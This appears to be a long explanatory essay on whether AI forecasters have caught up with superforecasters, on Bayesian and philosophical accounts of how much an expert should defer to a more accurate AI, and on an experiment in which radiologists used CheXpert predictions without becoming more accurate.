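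In August, Dominus tested 527 entrants against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 had done clearly worse and none had done clearly better. Without the correction, two entrants, Cassi's program and the superforecasters, appeared to beat the market. About 90 entrants were close enough to the market that their true advantage could be zero. If it were zero for all of them, luck alone would produce about two apparent winners.

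Dominus argues that both results should count without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but not for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had the best score.

The test compared entries with the price on the due date. That price was ten days newer than the one entrants had seen and had a Brier score about 9 percent lower, so the test was harder than the comparison with the older price that Dominus describes. Copying the older price would have earned about 70.9 on the index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 scored higher than that, though some were probably just lucky. The harder test may still be right for programs that could look up the latest price online.

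Luck is therefore a plausible explanation for why Cassi ranked above the superforecasters. It is a much weaker explanation for why people and AI generally perform at similar levels, because Metaculus chooses its ten bots on one set of questions and compares them with the pros on another. A bot chosen because it was lucky on the first set would not be expected to be lucky again on the second.

Good Judgment suspects that the leading systems mostly repeat market prices. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, certainly did, as its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. But copying even the fresher price would have scored 72.3, well below Cassi's 76.6. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

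Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The company says the AI system matched the market but relied heavily on it, whereas superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100 percent and the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The cut happened, giving the superforecasters a Brier score of 0, while a forecast of 92 percent would have scored 0.0064. Such a small difference at one meeting is weak evidence of greater skill, and the Federal Reserve normally holds only eight meetings a year.

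### Forecasters who changed their minds

In July 2026 a few top superforecasters said they were no longer confident they could beat AI bots, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The article doesn't name them, so readers can't check their records or find out what persuaded them.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that AI was now close to doing so. He had thought that forecasting depended on judgement people acquire by living in the world, but he now suspects that human forecasters often use judgement because the full analysis would take too long. A program can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, an AI forecasting system read Ethiopian election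 results in Amharic.

That system belongs to Preseen, an AI forecasting company that de Neufville works with, so he too has an interest in AI being judged to have caught up. So do Cassi, FutureSearch and Mantic, which build AI forecasters. Good Judgment has the opposite interest. Metaculus, which runs the contests, also sells the services of its pro forecasters.

De Neufville cites the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament in which Preseen's program came third in spring 2026. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first. He compares these results to exhibition matches. That comparison is about right, because a cup has only around fifty questions and luck plays a large part in who wins.

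AI may match human forecasters without soon far surpassing them, as it did chess players. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI wouldn't be able to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. They think much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. The results of the 2026 contests so far fit their view, but they would also fit if AI were still improving and just passing the human level. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be clear within about two years.

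### How well forecasters predicted AI itself

Judging how soon AI will catch up is itself a forecast about AI, and superforecasters have a poor record on those. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to predict long-term dangers and nearer-term events. On the 38 nearer-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall and did much better than educated members of the public, according to the institute.

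AI was an exception to this good record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did far better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either group had expected, and that the superforecasters were further off than the experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Those forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

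These misses are correlated. If AI progresses faster than a forecaster assumed, most of that forecaster's predictions about AI will be too low, so ten misses may come from one mistaken assumption.

But forecasters kept making the same mistake after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. In March 2025, Todd himself had argued that there was a significant chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype, but his predictions for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, were also too low.

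Other people overestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario that Kokotajlo and others had published in 2025. They measured progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and later revised that figure to about 75 percent.

Superforecasters may do so badly here because they give extra weight to things staying as they are. This usually works, because most things change slowly, but in a field that changes fast it makes forecasts too low. Metaculus includes the same advice in the standard instructions for its own bots, which don't seem to avoid the problem either. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, according to Alexander, and AI did so within months.

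Superforecasters were less conservative about their own field. In the February 2026 LEAP survey, their median forecast was that AI would beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2033. All three dates now look too late, or nearly so. If superforecasters had mainly wanted to protect their standing, they would probably have named the latest date.

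Many forecasters didn't think losing to AI on ForecastBench would mean much. Good Judgment shows that respondents who expected an early AI win often attributed it to the old human baseline and the data-heavy questions. They could accept that AI would win on the benchmark and still believe they were the better forecasters.

### Sound doubt and motivated doubt

Good Judgment's objections aren't wrong just because it earns money from superforecasters, and its point about teamwork still stands. Changing the standard of evidence when the score changes is a better sign of motivated doubt. In April, when people were ahead, the company called their advantage on market questions "striking". In July it dismissed a comparison that used the same human forecasts, saying the race had ended two years earlier. It had already mentioned the age of those forecasts in April, but it gave the problem much more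 weight once the result was unwelcome.

A reasonable skeptic can say in advance what result would change their mind. Good Judgment partly did this by proposing a live contest with regular updates, a range of time horizons and questions from real decision-makers, but it didn't say what score would persuade it that AI had caught up. It also predicted that the basic flaw would remain in the institute's autumn round if the design stayed the same.

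In July Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and cited the professional forecasters' large leads over AI there, in effect accepting the Metaculus contests as a test of whether AI had caught up. Most of that lead had gone by the next two published results. Anyone who relied on the contests in July should have come much closer by December to believing that AI had reached parity.

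Claims from people who want AI to win need the same scrutiny. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his program had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Founders whose programs lost money are less likely to mention it. Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence that the program has better judgement than people, because a program can check hundreds of markets a week, which few people have time to do, and bet on the few with obvious mistakes.

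### Forecasting with AI help

Forecasters can also combine their own judgement with a program's. Tetlock and colleagues tested this on 991 people, using assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. They told one assistant to reason like a superforecaster and the other to be overconfident and neglect how often similar events had happened before. People who could consult either assistant were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than people with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Since even the badly instructed assistant helped, some of the benefit probably came from the information or arguments it supplied, or from the effort of discussing the question. Most participants were not superforecasters, so the experiment can't show whether a top forecaster would benefit.

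ForecastBench allows a useful comparison because a market price is already a good forecast. The institute runs its own AI models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus found that models without the price scored 51.5 on the index, barely better than answering 50 percent every time. Models given the price scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it, so their changes made the forecast worse on average.

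The superforecasters scored 75.6 with the same kind of help, so their changes seem to have improved on the price. Both groups saw the price, which was more accurate than what the models could produce alone, but they differed in how well they knew when to depart from it. The weight the price deserves depends on its accuracy and on how much of the evidence behind it the forecaster already has.

Evidence from 2024 market prices may not apply to 2026 bots, however. To find out whether a superforecaster can still improve on a bot's forecasts, researchers would have to score the bot alone, the person alone and the two together on the same new questions. The Metaculus contests don't separate these cases cleanly because, as de Neufville notes, top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Some of the pros' remaining 0.26-point lead may therefore come from AI.

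## How far a weaker judge should defer to a better one

Superforecasters who saw a market price seem to have known when to depart from it. Any expert who sees a more accurate AI's answer must also decide when to depart from that answer, and probability theory provides a standard for the decision.

### How much an AI's answer should count

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence E should change the probability of a claim H. It is easiest to use with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

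ln [P(H|E) / P(not H|E)] = ln [P(H) / P(not H)] + ln [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

P(H|E) is the probability of the claim H given the evidence E. The left side is the log-odds after seeing the evidence, and the first term on the right is the log-odds before. The last term is the strength of the evidence, which depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The strengths of independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

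Suppose that an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time and an expert 80 percent, whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the expert is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is. The AI's answer then has a strength of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the expert's own judgement has a strength of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. When the two disagree, the difference of 1.56 favours the AI. In ordinary odds, that is

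(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.04 = 4.75

The AI is right in about 83 percent of their disagreements, so the expert should adopt its answer unless new evidence about the case favors her own by more than 4.75 to 1. If she has already used a faint shadow to reach her answer, she can't count it again as a reason to keep that answer.

Unusual confidence can be a good reason to override the AI, because the expert's 80 percent accuracy is an average over easy and hard cases. If a radiologist's record shows that she is right 98 percent of the time when she calls a finding unmistakable, her accuracy on those findings is higher than the AI's usual 95 percent. But such cases are probably easy for the AI too, so she would also need to know its record on them.

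The odds of 4.75 to 1 are also an average over both kinds of disagreement. If only one patient in ten has a disease, the odds are 9 to 1 against it before anyone looks at the scan. When the AI's answer is yes and the expert's is no, the odds of disease are 4.75 × 1/9, which gives a probability of about 35 percent. When the answers are reversed, it is only about 2 percent. So when the two disagree about a rare disease, an expert can have good reason to doubt the AI's positive result, and even more reason to doubt her own. If the AI's output already allows for how rare the disease is, she shouldn't correct for it again.

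### When both make the same mistakes

The AI and the expert rarely make errors independently. A blurred image misleads both the software and the radiologist, and software that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes too. In the table, the two accuracies stay the same and only the number of errors that the AI and the expert share changes.

| Out of 1,000 cases | No shared errors | Independent errors | 30 shared errors | 50 shared errors |
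|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 750 | 760 | 780 | 800 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 200 | 190 | 170 | 150 |
| Only the expert right | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 100% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 94.1% |
| Odds for the AI when they disagree | 4 to 1 | 4.75 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 | AI always right |

The more errors the expert and the AI share, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is right. In the last column, the expert makes every mistake the AI makes, and an answer they agree on is slightly less reliable than the AI's answers in general. An expert who looked at the AI's answer before forming her own view may be close to this case, because she could simply be repeating it. Agarwal and colleagues found that professional radiologists tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

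Shared errors also weaken the case for overriding the AI. Even with no shared errors, the odds still favour the AI by 4 to 1, so an expert with this record can't justify keeping her own answer just because she and the AI make different kinds of mistakes.

### Whether to replace one's own reasons

Few people could do these calculations for every case. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of a weather app that shows a 30 percent chance of a hurricane hitting London. To apply Bayes' rule, users would need to have some idea of how likely the app was to show exactly that number, and most of them have never thought about hurricanes in London. A simpler rule is to adopt the expert's probability. Bayesians usually write this as a condition on what a person believes before hearing the report:

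P(H | the expert's probability is x) = x

Roussos argues that this version keeps some of the difficulties of using Bayes' rule. In his own version, the expert's report directly sets the person's new probability, so nobody has to judge beforehand how likely that report was. Either way, adopting the number works perfectly if the expert is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. Even if the expert isn't calibrated, a layperson will usually do better with the expert's number than with a guess. Roussos is mainly concerned with policymakers who know little about the subject, whereas a radiologist who adopts an AI's number this way discards useful information from her own reading.

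In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2014) thinks that a rational person should often let an authority's belief replace their other reasons for or against a claim, instead of adding it to them. This applies when the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out themselves. They don't have to forget their own reasons. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh that against the law.

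The main argument for replacement comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory of political authority Zagzebski adapted. Suppose someone gives a better judge's view extra weight, but not always enough to change their own mind. They make mistakes at the better judge's rate when they adopt that judge's view, and at their own, higher rate when they don't. Raz concludes that they can match the better judge only by letting that judge's view replace theirs every time.

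The figures for independent errors seem to support Raz. An expert who always follows the AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 875 right (760 + 95 + 20).

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to choose green on only 75 percent of trials, so they are right 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, of the time.

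Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that an expert's opinion is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. An authority's word might outweigh a person's other reasons every time without replacing them, as in the example, where the AI's answer, at 2.94, outweighs the expert's, at 1.39, in all 230 disagreements. The expert who scored 875 went wrong by giving the AI's answer too little weight, and Raz's argument doesn't show that weighing itself is a mistake. Raz also assumed that no other relevant information was available, and in that case the two views lead to the same answer.

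The two approaches lead to different levels of confidence when the expert and the AI agree. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that replacement gives problematic results when a person already shares the authority's belief. If the expert in the example replaces her reasons with the AI's answer, she should be 95 percent confident. If she counts both and their errors are independent, she should be 98.7 percent confident, which makes an error almost four times less likely. That difference could decide whether a patient needs another test before surgery. But if she and the AI share most of their errors, her own reading adds almost nothing, so she loses little by replacing it. *To preempt or not to preempt* similarly concludes that a person should not always add an authority's reasons to their own, nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

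Absurd advice is another difficulty for replacement. Lackey quotes Zagzebski's example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski answers that such an instruction can give the patient a reason to stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can recognise the instruction as absurd only by comparing it with what they already know, so they are still weighing the advice. This objection seems right, and it matters for AI systems because they sometimes make mistakes that no competent person would make.

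Lackey also argues that people do worse by always following an authority than by making an exception when they know it is wrong, are certain it is wrong, or find its advice highly doubtful. Only the exception for knowledge is guaranteed to help, because nobody can know something false. Suppose the expert in the example feels certain that the AI is wrong in 40 of their disagreements and overrides it each time, but is right in only 10. She corrects 10 errors and introduces 30, so her score falls from 950 to 930. Whether the exception for certainty helps depends on how often she is right when she feels certain, which she can learn only from cases where somebody later established the right answer.

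Her last objection is that people who let an authority replace their reasons have little cause to look for other evidence. If the authority later turns out to be unreliable, they have almost nothing else to rely on.

### AI as an authority or an adviser

Zagzebski's account allows an authority to be something other than a person, according to the review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Philosophers have started to apply the dispute to AI. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, but he rejects the view that their output should replace a user's own reasons. He argues that the usual objections to replacement are stronger for AI because its workings are opaque and it often fails without warning. He thinks users should treat a system's output as one reason among others, which also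 keeps them engaged and slows the loss of their skills.

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that an AI system cannot be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding. Even if they are right, the system is no less likely to be correct when it disagrees with a person. A radiologist who wants to know whether a patient has pneumonia should give an accurate program's answer the same weight whether or not the program understands anything.

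Understanding matters more when someone has to explain the decision. Lackey thinks a good adviser should be able to give reasons and answer challenges. Her example is an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a competent colleague who gave her the diagnosis but no details. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks she isn't in a position to assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions. A doctor who passes on a program's unexplained result is in much the same position. She can be right to believe the result and still need to examine the scan before she talks to the patient.

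### Better information and better judgement

An adviser can deserve deference for having more information or for drawing better conclusions from the same information. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, calls the first kind of adviser a database expert and the second an analyst expert. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses this distinction to work out what to do when an adviser has excellent judgement but lacks a relevant fact.

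In Elga's example, a weather forecaster gives rain a 5 percent chance, unaware that somebody has been secretly seeding the clouds. The cloud-seeder shouldn't adopt the 5 percent, but shouldn't ignore it either. They should estimate what the forecaster's probability would be if she knew about the seeding:

P(H | the adviser's probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

Here X is whatever the person knows and the adviser doesn't.

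Doctors often have information that the software lacks, because many medical programs receive only the image. Suppose that software estimates from a chest X-ray that a patient has a 10 percent chance of having tuberculosis. The doctor knows that the patient shared a room last winter with someone who had the disease. If such contact is 18 times as common among patients with tuberculosis as among those without it, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2:1, and the probability from 10 percent to 67 percent. The doctor can reach this conclusion while accepting that the software reads X-rays better than she does.

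This works only if the extra fact adds something to what the image already shows. If the software has responded to a swollen lymph node on the X-ray, the doctor shouldn't raise the probability again for the same swelling.

Zagzebski's view can accommodate this case if the software is an authority only on what the image shows. The doctor can then replace her own reading of the X-ray with the software's and still combine it with the patient's history. Deciding where the software's authority ends is harder, especially when its developers don't say what information it uses.

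When the expert and the AI have the same evidence, Elga proposes that the expert's confidence in being right after a disagreement should equal the chance she would have given herself of being right in similar circumstances, before thinking the question through. In the example with independent errors, she would have expected to be right in 40 of 230 disagreements, so after disagreeing she should give her own answer about a 17 percent chance.

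Elga lets the circumstances include how absurd the other answer looks. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each and the other $280, the first can reasonably be confident that the second made a mistake. But the circumstances can't include the detailed reasoning that led to the disputed answer. A radiologist can cite the software having received the wrong patient's scan, but not her own conviction that the shadow is a fracture, because her ability to judge such shadows is already part of her 80 percent.

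Elga supports this with an argument about circular evidence. If the expert sides with herself in all 230 disagreements and records each one as the AI's mistake, she will count herself as always right and the AI as right only 77 percent of the time. She has learned nothing about the accuracy of either, because she used her own answers to grade both. Radiologists often have nothing to check such a count against, whereas chess players have the results of their games.

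### The broken leg and the record of overrides

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* contains the best-known justification for overriding a formula. If a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would override the formula.

The formula's odds are 9 to 1 that the professor will go, so a new fact should reverse the prediction only if it is more than nine times as likely on evenings when he stays home as on evenings when he goes out. A freshly broken leg easily meets this standard, but looking tired at lunch doesn't, although it may feel like the kind of personal detail that a formula leaves out.

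Few of the reasons experts give for overriding a formula are as good as the broken leg. It is persuasive because anyone can verify it and see what it implies without a theory of the professor's personality. The formula leaves it out because it is rare.

Meehl's book compared clinical prediction, in which a person combines the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines them. He found about 20 studies comparing the two, and the formula did at least as well in every one. By 1989, when Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, nearly 100 such studies had produced almost the same result.

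*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, combined 136 studies. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than people on average. People were substantially more accurate in only 6 to 16 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. People did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews, where one might expect them to discover broken legs.

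Most of these studies compared a person with a formula, so they don't directly test what happens when a person can see the formula's answer and override it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe a study that did, in which clinicians tried to identify progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A formula classified 83 percent of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians got 58 percent right on their own and 75 percent when they could see the formula's answer. Less experienced clinicians improved from 63 to 68 percent. Both groups would have done better by copying the formula. Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions.

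That is a single diagnostic task, and the clinicians had no private information about the patients, so it may understate what a doctor can contribute at the bedside. But even a doctor with excellent private information can't improve on a very accurate AI by overriding it often. An AI that is right in 95 percent of yes-or-no cases makes 50 mistakes in 1,000. If an expert overrides it 100 times and catches all 50 mistakes, she also changes 50 correct answers to wrong ones, so her accuracy is no better than the AI's. Anyone who overrides the AI in more than 10 percent of cases, twice its error rate, will be less accurate than the AI alone.

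A realistic limit is much lower, because nobody catches every mistake. An expert who can spot 10 of the 50 must do so in fewer than 20 overrides. Meehl's example justifies an override based on a fact as decisive as a broken leg, but an expert who thinks they see such facts every day is probably wrong about most of them.

The limit depends on the AI's accuracy on the cases at hand. If developers tested software only on adults and a hospital uses it on children's scans, the 95 percent may no longer apply, and doctors could be right to override the software often. The limit also treats all errors as equally bad. A doctor who considers a missed cancer ten times worse than a needless biopsy should order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above about 9 percent, even when she accepts the software's result that the patient is probably healthy.

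## Why radiologists gained little from a more accurate AI

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well 227 professional radiologists decide how much weight to give an AI program's predictions, and published their latest analysis in August 2026. The program was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their answers towards its predictions, but on average their diagnoses were no better than without it.

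### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. They saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that a Stanford team trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each finding. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a white patch where the lung should contain air) and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it. For each finding, the radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

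Radiologists vary so much in skill that comparing a group with AI to a group without it would have required a very large number of them. The researchers therefore had every radiologist work both with and without AI, in one of three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | How they saw the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Different patients in each of the four conditions |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | The same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
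| 3 | 35 | 50 | The same patients, without AI and then with it |

Only designs 2 and 3 show how a radiologist's answer to the same case changes. In design 3, the answer might change simply because the radiologist looks at the X-ray again. In design 2, radiologists might remember the AI's prediction from an earlier session, but the researchers found no sign of this.

Five chest specialists, all with at least ten years' experience, each read all 324 X-rays and the clinical histories to determine the right answers. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50 percent.

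### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

The researchers scored the radiologists and the AI on how likely each was to give a higher probability of a finding to a random patient who had it than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists, but this varied by finding. It beat 89 percent of them at spotting collapsed lung tissue, but only 42 percent at spotting fluid in the lungs.

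A statistical formula that combined the radiologists' readings with the AI's predictions scored 0.88. The readings therefore contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked, and radiologists who combined the two well would have been more accurate than either alone.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent, but their average error hardly changed. The error is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the right answer, which counts as 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. It averaged 0.226 with the X-ray alone. AI predictions raised it by 0.003, which could easily be chance, and made the radiologists about 4 percent slower. The clinical history lowered the error by 0.009, a small but statistically clear improvement.

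Radiologists gained little on average because losses on some cases offset gains on others. They did better with AI when it gave a finding a probability close to zero, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. They also did better on cases where they had been unsure without AI, and worse where they had been confident that the finding was absent.

The pattern in radiologists' own confidence calls for some caution, because an unaided reading very close to zero is partly luck. A second reading would tend to be closer to the average even if the radiologist saw no AI prediction. Sorting cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem, because that probability doesn't change between readings.

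The losses are puzzling because someone who handled evidence correctly could ignore an uninformative prediction, so an extra prediction should never make them perform worse on average.

### Too little weight on the AI

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the radiologists' answers:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (AI evidence) + d × (own log-odds)

The AI evidence is how strong the AI's prediction is as evidence, measured in log-odds. Under Bayes' rule, b and d both equal 1 if the AI evidence includes only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information.

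In the best-fitting version, radiologists gave their own judgement nearly full weight (d = 0.88) and the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight (b = 0.26). Agarwal and colleagues use the term automation neglect for cases where b is smaller than d.

Suppose a radiologist gives a finding a 20 percent chance, and the AI's prediction is evidence of 9 to 1 in favour. (For a finding that 15 percent of patients have, this corresponds to an AI probability of about 61 percent.) If the two judgements are independent, the radiologist's new log-odds should be

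2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81

which is a probability of 69 percent. With the estimated weights, they are

0.26 × 2.20 − 0.88 × 1.39 = −0.65

which is about 34 percent. The radiologist should have concluded that the finding was probably present, but still thinks it is probably absent.

This mistake wastes the AI's help, but on its own it can't leave the radiologist worse off than without AI. If d is 1 and b is between 0 and 1, the new probability always lies between her original estimate and the correct one. Suppose she recommends follow-up whenever the probability is above 50 percent. If a partial update takes her from 20 percent to above 50, the full update would have too. So whenever the AI changes her decision, her new decision is the one that all the evidence supports. She may still be wrong about a particular patient, but on average she won't be wrong more often than she would have been alone.

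The argument requires d to be exactly 1. When d is 0.88, a radiologist who starts at 5 percent and then sees a completely uninformative prediction ends up at 7 percent. That error is too small to account for the losses in the experiment.

### Counting the same shadow twice

A more serious mistake is signal dependence neglect, in which people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it is partly based on information they have already seen. Radiologists can easily make this mistake because the AI analyzes the same image they do.

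Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and gives airspace opacity a 30 percent chance, while the AI gives it 40 percent. If 15 percent of patients have the condition, a prediction that high would normally be evidence of nearly 4 to 1 in favour. But if the AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence, and she should stay at 30 percent.

If she treats the prediction as independent and gives it full weight, her estimate rises to 62 percent. With the weights from the experiment, it rises to 40 percent. Radiologists in the experiment typically treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability is above about 33 percent. She now recommends follow-up, although she has learned nothing new.

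She may even adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that among patients with this kind of shadow, the program usually gives about 60 percent to those who have an opacity and 40 percent to those who don't. Its 40 percent is then evidence against an opacity, so she should lower her estimate below 30 percent. She raises it instead, because 40 percent looks high compared with the 15 percent of all patients who have an opacity.

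The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their own probabilities on average, although correct use of the evidence would have lowered them. Underweighting alone can't explain why they moved in the wrong direction.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's evidence as separate:

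| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as separate | Share of cases | Observed change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The average change, weighted by share of cases, is +0.002. Smaller losses in other cases nearly cancel the large benefit in a quarter of the cases.

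### How firm the estimates are

The evidence is stronger for double-counting than for underweighting. The researchers compared three versions of their equation, and the one in which radiologists overlook the overlap fitted the data far better than the two in which they allow for it. The researchers hadn't announced this part of the analysis in advance, but the result held when they used a different statistical method and when they included more findings.

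The weights are less stable. When the researchers corrected each radiologist's own estimates for poor calibration and repeated the analysis, the best-fitting weights became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64. In this analysis, the radiologists still gave the AI too little weight, but they seemed to discount their own judgement almost as much. The 34 percent in the example is therefore only a rough guide to what a real radiologist would do.

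*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) questions the form of the equation as well. A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the AI's advice. The researchers showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's prediction of whether the person was over 21 and could revise their answer. The AI was right 76 percent of the time and the participants 61 percent.

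Participants left their answer unchanged in 78.6 percent of cases. When they changed it, they moved furthest if the AI contradicted something they had been almost certain about. The log-odds equation implies the opposite, because someone near 0 or 100 percent needs a great deal of evidence to move at all. A simpler rule, in which people ignore the AI if it agrees with them and otherwise move about halfway to 50 percent, fitted the average answers much better. If someone starts out thinking there is a 2 percent chance that a face is over 21, and the AI then rates it as probably over 21, this rule predicts a new answer of about 29 percent, while the log-odds equation predicts about 8 percent.

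Kovach and colleagues found hints of the same pattern in the radiologists' data. But the radiologists saw exact probabilities, which carry more information than a bare recommendation. Also, the log-odds equation fitted about a third of the online participants better than a more flexible version of the simpler rule did. In both experiments, people gave a more accurate AI too little weight. Telling the online participants how accurate the AI was made little difference.

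### Which cases to give to the AI

If radiologists combine evidence badly, a hospital might do better by dividing cases between them and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for airspace opacity. For each possible AI prediction, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who could see the prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and tried many values for the cost of a missed finding.

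If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51 percent. Most of those cases should go to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. The most accurate division would lead to fewer costly errors than giving every case to an unaided radiologist, and would save about $4.90 per patient.

Radiologists assisted by the AI get so few cases because they are seldom the best option. When the AI's probability is close to zero, its predictions help radiologists, but the AI does even better alone. When its probability is in the middle, radiologists beat the AI, but more reliably without seeing its prediction. By the same calculation, though, an ideal radiologist who combined the evidence correctly should see the AI's prediction in most of the costly cases.

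A hospital couldn't simply adopt this division. The calculation treats each finding separately, but a radiologist who must still check the same X-ray for a broken rib saves little time when the AI decides about opacity. Radiologists might also read X-rays differently if they knew they received only the cases the AI was uncertain about.

Two of the researchers tested a similar division of work in a different setting. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers used one experiment to work out the best arrangements and a second to try five of them. For each arrangement, accuracy in the second experiment was within 1.6 percentage points of their forecast.

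The best arrangement again let the AI decide the cases where its probability was close to 0 or 100 percent. People decided the rest after seeing the AI's prediction, but hiding the prediction from them worked almost as well. However, when people had to decide every case themselves, seeing the AI's predictions clearly improved their accuracy. So the radiologists' failure to gain doesn't hold for everyone. Laypeople may have had more to gain because they knew less about the subject.

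### Who gained

In the radiology experiment, 48 percent of participants did better with AI. Chance would make about half of them look better even if AI had no effect on anyone, so this figure alone doesn't prove that AI helps half of radiologists and harms the rest. But the radiologists did differ in how much weight they gave the AI, so some of the variation in its effect is probably real.

It is hard to tell beforehand which radiologists will benefit from AI. Years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict it.

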